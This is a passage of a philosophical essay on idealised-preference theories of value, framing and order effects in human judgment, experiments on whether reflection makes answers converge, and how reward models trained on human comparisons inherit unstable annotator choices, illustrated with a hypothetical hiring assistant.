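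Framing can affect even an idealised judge. If 600 people are at risk, "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" describe the same programme, and someone who knows every fact about it still has to think of it under some description. Brandt's requirement that facts be pictured vividly and repeatedly may strengthen the effect, since a person who keeps picturing 400 deaths will probably be influenced more by that description than someone who reads it once.

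Brandt's defender could have Martin go through every representation, but there are endlessly many, and the instructions would have to specify how often he repeats each one. The defender could instead choose the representation that best brings out what matters about the gap. That is sensible, but somebody then has to judge what matters, so the procedure is no longer value-free. With Tversky and Kahneman's pairs of gambles, people had a neutral reason to prefer one representation, since adding up the totals showed which pair paid more. Martin has no comparable reason for choosing between thinking of the calendar and thinking of the hospital bed.

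Philosophers also disagree about which facts the ideal person should have. Murphy (1999) notes that Henry Sidgwick and Peter Railton appealed to perfect or full information, while Brandt required only established facts. Don Loeb objected that Brandt's limit implausibly makes a person's good depend on the science of her day. The more demanding versions avoid this problem, but they need an adviser who knows far more than any human could.

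### An adviser who has lived every life

Perhaps nobody can fully learn from a description what it is like to live a particular life. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this makes the full-information approach unworkable. According to *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern's summary of the argument, defenders of the approach must choose between two kinds of adviser. An adviser who hasn't lived a life may lack information that only experience provides. The alternative is an adviser who has to live many lives, either remembering or forgetting the earlier ones.

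Suppose Eve wants to know whether she should spend her life in the village where she grew up. If her adviser lives each of her possible lives in turn and remembers them all, the earlier lives affect how the adviser experiences the later ones. Someone who never leaves the village has nothing to compare it with, and an adviser who has already lived in five cities can't experience village life that way. The adviser may find the village restful after the cities, or the cities overwhelming after the village. Even ten lives can be lived in 3,628,800 different orders.

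The adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all her memories at the end. The order of the lives then wouldn't affect how she experiences them, but each life may leave her with a different judgment. For example, she may have thought city people lonely when she was a villager and villagers bored when she was a city surgeon. She has to weigh these judgments when her memories return, and Sobel's opponents need to explain which outlook she weighs them from. It doesn't help to say that some procedure would combine them correctly without specifying the procedure.

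Rosati (1995) concentrates on this missing outlook. What she calls "Ideal Advisor" accounts appeal partly because they seem to provide a standard for comparing very different lives, even if nobody can apply it in practice. Norlin explains her doubt about that standard with ice cream. Someone who chooses liquorice over peach keeps the tastes she already had, but someone who chooses between a life of close attention to other people and a life of stubborn insensitivity is also choosing which sensibilities to develop. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so adaptable that she had no personality of her own with which to prefer either.

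Rosati also argues that a person may have no reason to care what her adviser wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate, who needn't order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of herself is obsessed with it. Shemmer (2011) raises a related worry in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, we learn about John's goals and nothing about what is good for the neighbour. Similarly, if an adviser has new goals, what she wants for her former self may reflect only those goals. We could require the adviser to be benevolent, but that means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the theory was supposed to define.

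Shemmer also imagines an adviser who undergoes a religious conversion while becoming fully informed. The convert wants his actual self to convert too, although the actual self would find this unreasonable even after hearing the advice. The information permits the conversion but does not require it, so the same facts could have left the adviser an unbeliever who gave different advice.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He adds that her arguments apply to full information and not to every kind of informed desire. A theory that asked what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing might satisfy Rosati herself. Beaulieu also defends the full-information account in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, arguing that it doesn't ignore a person's ideals about who to be, because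 those ideals are already part of her motivation.

Norlin's reply helps a designer who only wants advice about hiring, because Martin doesn't need to live every life to judge Eve's application fairly. But a designer who drops the requirement of full information has to decide how much Martin should learn. If Martin would favour Eve after reading three references but reject her after reading a fourth, "everything he could learn in a week" and "everything he could learn in a month" may define different targets.

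Gwern suggests dropping Sobel's requirement that the adviser never make a mistake, on the grounds that a follower of any moral theory might err in some situation, so the requirement would count against every theory. This works if the adviser's judgment is evidence of what is good, but not if her judgment is what makes something good, because then there is nothing for her to be mistaken about.

### Why idealise at all?

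David Enoch turns this point into a challenge in *Why Idealize?* (2005), where he compares a person's responses to a watch. We have a reason to keep the watch's battery charged because the time is independent of the watch, and a watch with a flat battery will show the wrong time. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct, and we would have no such reason to charge the battery.

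Many theorists hold that people's attitudes make things valuable. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch's later reply to Sobel, points out that these theorists rarely count all of our actual responses, and instead require attitudes that are calm, informed and consistent. If these conditions help people recognise what is valuable, the value already existed and the attitudes don't create it. If the conditions don't do that, the theorists need another reason for preferring them, and avoiding embarrassing results is a weak one.

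*Normative Reasons* argues that even if colours depend on how observers respond, we can still build some idealisation into what makes a colour judgment true. It also argues that the way people talk about reasons assumes only that they can be mistaken about them, which doesn't require reasons to exist independently of everyone's responses. Dependence on responses is therefore compatible with idealisation, but a designer would still need to know which idealisation to use. The D65 and D50 lamps suggest that the choice may be partly a matter of convention.

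A second answer is that people's desires concern how things really are. *On the limits of idealized values* (Joe Carlsmith, 2021) gives the example of Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is actually a robot with no feelings. Telling Alfred this helps him pursue what he already cares about, which is a reason to tell him even if nothing is valuable independently of anyone's attitudes.

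I think this is a good answer to Enoch, but it covers only mistakes like Alfred's. Another of Carlsmith's characters, Harriet, wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't. Most idealisers would remove the cruel desire and keep the wish. But both are hers, and neither rests on a false belief. Preferring the wish because it is a desire about desires assumes that such desires have more authority, which is a further claim about value.

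### Circularity, indeterminacy and passivity

Carlsmith criticises a view he calls *idealising subjectivism*, which holds that something is valuable for a person because she would have certain attitudes towards it if she went through some idealisation process. He had treated this view as roughly his best guess about the nature of value, and he still thinks that people can make mistakes about how to get what they want. But he doubts that idealising subjectivism provides a single authoritative standard.

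He thinks the difficulty is that people don't contain a written goal. If a robot has "maximise paperclips" stored in its memory, its engineers can make it cleverer while checking that the goal stays the same. But they can also read the goal directly, so they don't need to idealise the robot to discover it. Human beliefs, desires and habits are tangled together. Idealisation is supposed to turn that tangle into a set of values, so nobody can identify the values beforehand and check that the process preserved them.

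*Circularity* arises when we let the person choose the process. If we rely on her actual attitudes, they may conflict, and she couldn't be wrong about how to idealise herself. If we rely on her idealised attitudes, we need a process to produce them, and then another to choose that process, much like the regress over good conditions. Carlsmith thinks it wouldn't help to require that she endorse the process after going through it, because such endorsement is too easy to obtain. Someone who could brainwash her into loving paperclips could probably also make her believe that the brainwashing had enlightened her.

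Even if everyone agreed to use full information, indeterminacy would remain. A person's values may depend on which of two novels she reads first, or which of two friends she meets first, even if she eventually has all the same experiences. Carlsmith also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with mirror-like machines. The machines compute something he can't explain to the present Carlsmith, though he says it is a bit like happiness. The present Carlsmith would rather have happy puppies. The galaxy-brained Carlsmith says this would be a terrible mistake, and it isn't clear whether he has seen something precious or his values have just become alien.

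Carlsmith uses *passivity* to mean treating every choice as an attempt to match a standard that lies elsewhere. Suppose a woman believes that she should do whatever she would do with full information. One day she has full information and asks herself what to do. By her rule, she should do whatever she would do in this very situation. But she would try to do what she should, so the rule is circular. More information can't help her, so at some point she has to choose without consulting a better-informed version of herself.

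From this Carlsmith concludes that people must in part decide who to become. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* books. Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self, even if every reasonable process led to it. Idealised selves can still serve as advisers, and Carlsmith sometimes finds it useful to imagine one who can travel anywhere and see how his actions affect people. But he has to choose how much to defer to them. He admits that he hasn't worked out how such a choice can follow no standard without being arbitrary, though he notes that a person making it isn't indifferent, as they would be when tossing a coin between identical options.

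One commenter on his essay pointed out that nobody chooses their advisers from outside their own history. This seems right, and it limits how far deciding can replace discovering. If Martin decides what kind of manager to be just after an argument with his boss, the argument will affect the decision. He can take responsibility for the decision and revise it later, but a designer who records it that afternoon has still recorded an answer given in one context.

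### Acting for someone who hasn't decided

Suppose a hiring assistant predicts that, after a year's reflection, Martin would disregard career gaps in 55% of the ways the year might go and remain wary of them in the other 45%. If Martin already has a settled value that reflection would uncover, 55% is weak evidence about it, and the assistant should look for more. On Carlsmith's account, he may not have one yet. If the assistant starts disregarding gaps anyway, then after a thousand applications Martin will be managing the people it chose and will be used to its way of choosing, so it will have helped to bring about the attitude it predicted.

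An assistant that took this seriously would separate questions of fact from questions that Martin still has to decide. If he had misread a date, it could correct him. On career gaps, it could tell him that he might reasonably go either way, show him what each policy would mean for applicants, and avoid irreversible steps until he chose. The colleague would still have to word the question, but Martin would at least know that he was making a decision, not reporting one he had already made. Shemmer proposes a limit on ideal advisers that would also suit a machine: they shouldn't give advice unless someone the person has good reason to trust could, in principle, see the justification for it.

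Sometimes the assistant can't wait. Williams, in *Decision making under indeterminacy*, describes two ways to act when there is no settled fact to act on. One is to remain uncertain and keep track of past actions so that later ones don't conflict with them. The other is to make up one's mind, arbitrarily if necessary, and then really hold the judgment. The second suits a person deciding about her own life. But if the assistant does this for Martin, the judgment is the assistant's, so it is more honest to keep records and tell him what it did.

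### What indeterminacy leaves standing

The strongest reply to the fifth view accepts much of it. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest, yet some people are plainly bald. A commenter on Gwern's summary applies this to Sobel, arguing that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, we can conclude that neither life is better for her. A theory that always picked a winner would be too precise.

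Carlsmith grants that a good deal may survive disagreement. Hardly any plausible version of him would devote its resources to eating bricks or torturing cats, so those really would be mistakes for him. People can also reject a voting method that makes everyone lose horribly before they agree on the best one. In symbols, if S is the set of acceptable idealisations, then

x is determinately better than y if every s in S ranks x above y

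This resembles the fourth view's rule, with idealised versions of Martin in place of framings. Exactly who belongs in S doesn't matter when every reasonable choice of S gives the same result. Suppose 60 of 100 idealised Martins would interview Eve, 40 would phone her first, and none would throw away her application unread. The assistant can rule out throwing it away unread without knowing which Martins are the most ideal.

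But the size of this core depends on which idealisations count. If S includes every process that could change Martin's mind, it includes brainwashing him into approving of almost anything, and no ranking is shared by every version of him. We therefore need to distinguish insight from manipulation. Carlsmith considers a test on which we distrust any influence that would have worked whatever its message. But people become attached to their home towns in much this way, since they would have loved another town if they had grown up there. The test also misses manipulation that works because of its message. Carlsmith imagines a novel, free of falsehoods and bad logic, that turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about it may regard it as brainwashing, while those who have read it say it gave them insight.

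We can exclude extreme influences, such as a blow to the head, without settling that dispute, and the worst outcomes may remain ruled out however we classify the novel. For a system whose main danger is catastrophe, this is a substantial reply.

A related reply is that several answers may all be good. If Eve has to choose between two careers and well-informed versions of her would flourish in either, the lack of a single right choice does her no harm. This reply is more persuasive about Eve's choice of career than about Martin's choice of whom to interview. If 60 idealised Martins would interview her and 40 would turn her down, both decisions may be acceptable by Martin's standards, but Eve loses her chance of a job if he turns her down. She can fairly ask why she should be the one to lose out when his values don't settle the question.

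One of Carlsmith's readers recommends idealisation as a rule of thumb rather than a definition of what is good. People who are busy avoiding a disaster could hand the harder questions to safer, better-informed successors, moving in small steps and letting each successor choose the next. The reader expects this to lose its value once the most obvious and urgent problems are dealt with, and accepts that even the early steps involve value judgments. A designer can thus defend a set of conditions as better than the present ones without claiming that they are the best or that they make the answer true.

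### Opportunities and roles

Some writers would replace idealised preferences with a different target. Robert Sugden rejects both the inner rational agent and the idea that policy should satisfy the preferences such an agent would have. In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), he proposes judging economic arrangements by how far they let people get whatever they want and are willing to pay for, even if their wants are inconsistent. An arrangement that offers everything another does and something more gives people more opportunity, whatever they choose.

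Under this criterion, an assistant that lets Martin interview Eve, phone her or turn her down is better than one that only lets him interview her or turn her down. The comparison doesn't depend on what he would pick or how anyone words the question. But the criterion can't rank two assistants when each offers an option the other lacks. It also suits a system that offers people choices better than one that has to make them. And giving Martin more options doesn't help Eve, whose opportunity depends on which one he takes.

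*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, proposes aligning AI systems with standards that suit their social roles. A system with a narrow task would follow criteria for that task, and a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. Everyone with a relevant stake would negotiate and agree on these standards. The paper argues that preferences are a poor target for a system with broad responsibilities, because they change, they depend on context, and people build them from deeper reasons and values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that many systems with different standards can serve people whose values conflict.

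Managers and applicants might agree that the hiring assistant must never count a career gap against someone without first asking about it. Eve would then get a phone call whether it was Martin's busy morning or his free afternoon. Managers and applicants could accept this rule for different reasons, and nobody would have to find out what an ideal Martin would think about gaps.

Framing can still affect the agreement. In the 1941 survey, most Americans would not allow speeches against democracy, but fewer than half would forbid them. If the firm's stakeholders responded the same way to a proposal to ban calls to former employers, the proposal would win a majority under one wording and lose under the other. The person who writes the first draft also has an advantage, much like the person who sets a default. After the parties adopt a rule, someone has to interpret it, for instance by deciding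 whether a brief note on a résumé already explains the gap.

Negotiation does give each side a reason to notice wording that favours the other and to propose an alternative, because applicants and managers want different things. Consulting Martin alone lacks this protection. The rule is also public, and Eve can challenge it in a way she can't challenge a prediction about Martin's idealised judgment.

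How much framing matters depends on where the norm gets its authority. If that authority comes from people's actual agreement, a different wording could have produced a different rule, but that doesn't make the present one mistaken. But an agreement reached under threat, or after one side misled the other, has little authority. If we ask what the parties would have agreed to with fair information and equal power, we are idealising again and have to say which conditions are fair. For a hiring assistant, a short list of conditions, such as no threats, no lies and a vote for the applicants' representatives, may be enough, because the parties can renegotiate the rule next year. People who can't reopen an agreement have much more reason to object to the conditions under which others made it.

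## Does reflection bring conflicting answers together?

If the firm's managers and applicants had weeks to reconsider their rule about career gaps, the wording they started with might stop mattering. Martin's busy morning might also stop mattering if he thought about Eve for long enough. The first view relies on reflection having something like this effect. On the third view, reflection should have this effect when people notice their own mistakes, while on the fifth view that is doubtful. Experiments have tested parts of the question, but they measure different kinds of convergence.

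### Consistency, order independence and agreement

Martin's answers could converge in three ways:

- *Consistency*: he notices that he has refused both to interview Eve and to turn her down, and changes one answer to fit the other.
- *Order independence*: he ends up with the same answer whichever wording or document he meets first.
- *Agreement*: he and other managers end up with the same answer as each other.

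People can become consistent without becoming order-independent. Suppose 80 of 100 managers favour interviewing Eve after reading one wording, and 30 of another 100 favour it after reading a different wording. Each manager then reads the wording the other group saw and sticks with their first answer. All 200 are now consistent, but the gap between the groups is still 50 percentage points. Managers could also be order-independent and still disagree with each other, if they held different settled opinions.

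A designer who has already chosen Martin as the overseer mainly needs order independence. Agreement between possible overseers matters if the designer also wants to claim that choosing someone else would have made no difference.

On the first view, framing and order effects should shrink as people get more time and expertise. On the third view, people who see that their answers conflict should also disown one as a mistake, and good arguments should mostly move people away from mistakes. On the fifth view, people will make their answers more consistent, but the result should depend on where they began. This view is also compatible with experts being as easily swayed as anyone else, and with arguments moving people in both directions.

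### Philosophers told to reflect

Moral philosophers have spent years thinking about invented dilemmas, so they should be a good group for testing the effect of expertise. *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

Each participant rated two stories about a runaway boxcar that is about to kill five people. In one (Switch), someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the other, someone stops it either by pushing a hiker in front of it (Push) or by dropping a person onto the track through a trapdoor (Drop). On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), Switch averaged 3.2 when people rated it first and 4.2 when they rated it after Push or Drop. When Switch came first, 24% gave Push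 and Switch the same rating, compared with 45% when Push came first. The order of the stories affected philosophers' ratings about as much as other participants'.

The participants also chose between a safe and a risky response to a disaster, as in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. Among philosophers, 79% took the risk when the first disaster they saw was worded in terms of deaths, and 32% when it was worded in terms of lives saved. Among the other participants, the figures were 83% and 43%.

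Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and "different ways of describing the case", and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first boxcar story, twice as long as the other participants, but this didn't detectably reduce either effect. Neither did expertise in these particular problems or having a stable opinion about them beforehand. Forty percent of the philosophers said they'd had such an opinion about the boxcar cases. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two boxcar stories equally when Switch came first and 56% did when it came second. The shift was smaller among the other philosophers (42% and 52%), although the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

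A defender of the first view can fairly object that 98 seconds is much less time than a free afternoon. The results for expertise are harder to dismiss, because the specialists had been thinking about such cases for much of their careers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by these results, and still suspect that people with enough expertise would not be swayed much.

The design also makes the boxcar ratings an imperfect test of order independence. Someone who read Switch first rated it before knowing about the other story, so the two groups answered with different information. The question that came closest to testing order independence was asked later, after everyone had read both stories. It concerned the *doctrine of double effect*, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. In a 2012 study by the same researchers,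 62% of philosophers accepted the doctrine after one order of cases and 46% after the other. This time the figures were 59% and 62%, a small difference in the opposite direction, so the earlier effect did not reappear.

Seeing both wordings may also help a little. Answers about the second disaster, which always had the opposite wording from the first, were closer to an even split. Schwitzgebel and Cushman think this counts against the idea that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", since the words mean the same whether they come first or second. People seem to have carried over something from their first answer, but philosophers did so no more than others.

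### Arguments about a sure thing

Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, once changed his answers after reflection. At a conference in Paris in 1952, the economist Maurice Allais gave him a puzzle like the one about $500,000 and $2.5 million, and Savage's choices broke a principle of his own theory.

Under his *sure-thing principle*, people should ignore any outcome that is the same whichever option they choose. Each decision in the puzzle can be described as a draw from 100 numbered lottery tickets. Whichever option a person picks, 89 of the tickets pay $500,000 in the first decision and nothing in the second. The other 11 tickets present the same choice in both decisions. The safer option pays $500,000 on all 11, while the riskier one pays $2.5 million on ten and nothing on the last. Someone who ignores the 89 tickets will therefore choose the safer option both times or the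 riskier option both times.

Savage changed his answer and wrote that he had "corrected an error", as the third view would predict. But in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden examine how he reasoned and argue that his correction doesn't show that economists can identify other people's errors.

In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would follow Savage. They gave 29 people a version of the puzzle, then had each person read an argument against their choice and choose again. Those who had broken the principle read Savage's case for it, and those who had followed it read Allais's case for breaking it. Breaking it was still the most common pattern afterwards, though the sample was small and the money was imaginary.

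When 147 people later took a similar test for real money, arguments changed many minds but barely changed how many people broke the principle. At first, 60 people broke it. After reading the argument for it, 32 of them followed it. But 33 of the 87 who had followed it at first broke it after reading the argument against it, so 61 people broke it in the end.

At first, people broke the principle in two opposite ways, about equally often. After the arguments, 50 of the 61 people who broke it did so in the way that Allais defended, choosing the safer option in the first decision and the riskier one in the second. Nobody had argued for the opposite pattern, and 16 people gave it up to follow the principle, while only two moved the other way. The third view seems right about mistakes of that sort, which people give up once someone points them out, but reflection left people divided where both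 sides had an argument.

Each person read only one argument, so neither experiment shows whether people who read both would reach the same judgment regardless of which they read first.

### When people see that their answers conflict

Perhaps people respond better to a conflict in their own answers than to someone else's argument. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this with 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University. Participants first decided which of several rules they wanted their choices between bets to follow. If the researchers drew one of these decisions for payment, and the participant had accepted the rule, the rule would determine their choices. Around 85% of participants accepted each of six standard rules. To check that people weren't accepting everything, the researchers also included a nonsensical opposite of each rule, such as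 "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A". Only about 10% accepted these.

Participants then chose between bets that the researchers had picked because such bets often lead people to break the rules. Those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Whenever someone's choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, the screen showed the choices and the rule together. The person could then change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone.

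| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| If you pick A over B once, always do so | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Pick the bet with the better chance of reaching every prize level | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
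| Mixing both bets with the same third bet shouldn't change your choice | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Replacing a part that two bets share shouldn't change your choice | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| All six standard rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Nonsensical opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

(In the remaining cases, people changed both or made changes that still conflicted.)

When people removed a conflict, they changed their choices to fit the standard rule 79% of the time. That is good evidence for the third view, but they did so in fewer than half of all the conflicts. People may have left some conflicts alone because they were tired. The share left alone rose from 31% at the first opportunity to 40% at the last, though that difference could be chance.

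The results for the nonsensical rules suggest that people also change their choices just because a screen shows them a rule they once accepted. In an online version with 500 people, which tested only the rule about mixing bets, participants changed their choices to fit the standard rule in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its nonsensical opposite in 31%. People who did better on a test of careful reasoning were no more likely to change their choices to fit the standard rule (27%) than to drop it (30%). Those who did worse changed their choices more often than they dropped the rule (36% against 17%). If these corrections came mainly from careful thought, we would expect the opposite.

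Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the original design favoured the rules. They removed the nonsensical ones, which might have made the others look better by comparison, and called each remaining rule a "choice assistant". They also let people revise every choice connected with a rule at the same time, whether or not it conflicted. And they chose bets that people might have a reason to rank against the rules, such as these two:

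| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second bet | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both bets give a 20% chance of €30, but the first gives a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%, so the first is better under the rule about prize levels. But someone who takes the first bet has a 20% chance of winning nothing and seeing that the second would have paid €30. A person who wants to avoid that regret may knowingly choose the second bet.

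Herweg and colleagues tested 237 participants on four rules, and about a quarter of the response patterns were clear violations. In roughly 70% of these, the person kept breaking the rule after seeing their choices beside it, and declined to adopt it. In the other 30%, the person changed their choices to follow the rule and endorsed it. This doesn't flatly contradict the 79% that Nielsen and Rehbeck found, because Nielsen and Rehbeck let only people who had already accepted the rule revise their choices, while Herweg and colleagues also counted people who had never wanted to follow it.

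In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the original data and ran a new preregistered experiment with 451 people on the first rule in the table above. They confirmed that people want to follow the standard rules, but found good evidence that people see violations as mistakes only for the first two. They suggest that the other rules may be too complicated for people to recognise a violation even when someone points it out. If so, a designer who corrected Martin's answers using one of the harder rules couldn't count on him to recognise the correction as his own.

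Comparing two descriptions of the same decision may be easier than applying an abstract rule. Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball asked people to choose between risky options described in two ways. For example, a 25% chance of a prize could also be described as a 50% chance of entering a draw with a 50% chance of winning. According to Herweg and colleagues, people who had answered the two versions separately and then saw them together tended to make their answers match. In several experiments that let people revisit old choices without teaching them any rules, the choices also usually became more consistent.

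Robyn LeBoeuf and Eldar Shafir found something similar in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames* (2003). People who enjoyed thinking, as measured by a questionnaire, were as susceptible to framing as everyone else when each person saw only one version of a problem. But they gave more consistent answers than others when everyone later saw the other version too. Thoughtfulness seems to help once people have something to compare, which is a good reason to show Martin both wordings.

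But someone who aims for consistency may just repeat their first answer, in which case the first wording determines both answers. The experiments on rules have the same problem. Someone who picks A from three bets, and then B when only A and B are available, can satisfy the first rule by changing the second choice to A or the first to B. Nielsen and Rehbeck count either change as a correction. Their experiment measures consistency, so it could record complete success even if people's final choices depended on which bets they saw first.

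Agreement between people looks harder to reach. In Herweg and colleagues' experiment, almost half the participants each fitted one clear category. Of these, 24% never broke a rule, 24% broke one or more only by mistake, and 52% broke at least one deliberately. So after seeing the same rules and bets, people still disagreed about which rules to follow. Expertise doesn't necessarily help either. *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (2011) reports that extraversion is associated with different judgments about free will, even among experts on the subject.

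### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec use the term *coherent arbitrariness* for answers that are consistent with each other even though something irrelevant has set their overall level. In one experiment, 55 business students looked at six products, including computer accessories and wine. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price, so that 23 became $23, and said whether they would buy each product at that price. They then stated the most they would pay for each. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, which is a sensible order.

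The sum people first considered had a similar effect in the experiment with unpleasant noise. In a follow-up, people heard three different noises and considered 10, 50 and 90 cents in either rising or falling order. The first sum still influenced their demands after they had considered the others, so their demands depended on the order of the sums.

It is easy to see how answers could be coherent and arbitrary at once. Let v(t) be the payment someone wants for t seconds of noise. If longer noises are worse, a sensible person's answers must satisfy

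v(10) < v(30) < v(60)

Adding 20 cents to all three payments doesn't change their order, so someone who checks their answers against one another can correct the order without noticing that all three are too high or too low.

Whether this matters depends on how the system uses the answers. Suppose Martin reads an outstanding application first and then marks everyone else one point lower than he otherwise would. Their ranking doesn't change, so the lower marks make no difference if the firm interviews the ten best applicants from that batch. But if it interviews everyone who scores at least six, Eve doesn't get an interview because her mark has dropped from six to five. A designer can avoid this problem by asking Martin to compare applicants, although comparisons have framing effects of their own.

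Later experiments have raised doubts about the size of the effect. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated the noise experiment and found a much weaker effect. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Maniadis (2012) found little effect of arbitrary numbers on what people would pay or accept for ordinary goods and lotteries. A meta-analysis by Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides (2021) found a moderate average effect.

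The doubts concern the effect of irrelevant numbers on what people will pay or accept. Such numbers reliably affect estimates of unfamiliar facts, as in the replications by Klein and colleagues. The original experiments on valuation probably overstate how far an arbitrary starting number can move people. But whatever the size of the effect, they show why a designer can't treat orderly answers as proof that reflection has found a preference that already existed.

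### A test over several weeks

None of these experiments gives people weeks to think and then compares their final answers. An experiment that did could randomly assign managers to two groups. The first group would start by considering whether to interview applicants with career gaps, and would read the case for ignoring the gaps. The second would start by considering whether to reject those applicants, and would read the case for counting the gaps against them. Over four weeks, both groups would receive the same documents, arguments and wordings in opposite orders, and could revise earlier answers at any time.

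The managers would work alone, because in a discussion they might agree to get along. They would all answer both wordings, in random order, a week after the last session, so that the most recent document was no longer fresh in their minds. A third group would start like the first or the second, then wait the same number of weeks without reading anything further, because a gap between answers can also close when people forget how they started.

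If 70% of one group and 40% of the other initially favoured interviewing, the gap would be 30 points. The first view predicts that this gap will shrink towards zero, and shrink more than in the group that only waits. A sizeable remaining gap would support the fifth view, especially if each manager's own answers were consistent by then.

Showing that a gap has closed takes more people than showing that one exists. If opinion is evenly split at the end, the researchers need about 770 people in each main group to measure the gap to within five percentage points either way. Results from smaller samples can look like convergence even when they are too imprecise to show it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had only 66 philosophers in the condition most like their 2012 study. Of these, 55% accepted the doctrine of double effect after seeing the cases in one order and 54% after seeing them in the other.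 The margin of error on that difference ran from 26 points in one direction to 23 in the other, which includes both no effect and the 16-point effect they had found before.

Among recent studies, Herweg and colleagues' comes closest to this design in one respect, because it let everyone revisit all the choices connected with a rule. But the sessions lasted about 90 minutes, and the researchers randomised the order of decisions to keep order effects from biasing the results, not to test whether different orders led to different final answers. Boerstler and colleagues followed people for two weeks, but they did so to measure how stable answers are, and they gave people no new arguments.

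Even a final gap of zero wouldn't show that each manager would reach the same answer whichever document he read first. Suppose half the managers always finish with the answer they first leaned towards and the other half always finish with the opposite one. Each reading order would then produce an even split, although the order had decided every manager's answer. The researchers could look for this by giving each manager many applicants and randomising the order of the documents separately for each applicant. With 100 applicants, 50 in each order, they could measure the effect of order on Martin's answers to within about 20 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to detect a manager who always sides with the first document he reads, but not one whose answers shift by only ten points with the order.

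## Do models trained on people or simulating them inherit the variation?

Judging 100 applicants over several weeks is a lot of work for one manager, and an HCH tree would need more answers than Martin could give in a lifetime. In practice, a designer would train a model on his answers and consult the model instead. This would remove some of the contexts that affect Martin, such as hunger or rushing to a meeting. But the wording of a question could still matter, because the model learns from answers that people gave to particular wordings.

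Suppose the firm's records show which applicants Martin favoured but not how the colleague asked about them. The colleague asked whether to interview the person 70% of the time, and whether to turn them down the other 30%. Martin favours applicants like Eve with probability 0.3 under the first wording and 0.8 under the second, so a model that fits the records well will predict

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.45

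and Eve is out. A designer might have chosen a weighted average like this deliberately, but here the weights come from the colleague's habits. If the records do include the wording, the model can learn both figures, and the designer still has to decide which wording to put to it.

### Annotators who miss a swapped choice

Chatbot developers face this problem on a larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators see two responses to the same request and pick the better one. A *reward model* learns to score responses so that the ones people picked score higher, and developers then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. The standard formula treats each choice as a noisy reading of the difference between two scores:

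P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Developers often collect only one choice per pair, which makes sense if the scores don't depend on who answered or how the question looked.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly annotators hold their choices, using a method from psychology. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of two faces, secretly switched the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the switches at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*.

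Wu had 50 people each compare 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After four of the comparisons, Wu showed them the response they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked them to justify their choice. Participants failed to object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant picked an answer that explained the name "morning star" by Lucifer's association with Venus, then praised the swapped-in answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

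Wu counted a swap as detected only if the written justification mentioned it, so some people may have noticed a swap without being counted. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, for instance by describing them in a questionnaire afterwards.

The 91% also doesn't measure how many labels are wrong, because a real annotation platform stores the choice when the annotator clicks and doesn't then swap it. The experiment suggests that many annotators don't firmly remember what they chose or why, perhaps because they had no opinion, or had a mild one and forgot it. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, and that figure is more informative about the labels themselves.

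### What unreliable labels do to a reward model

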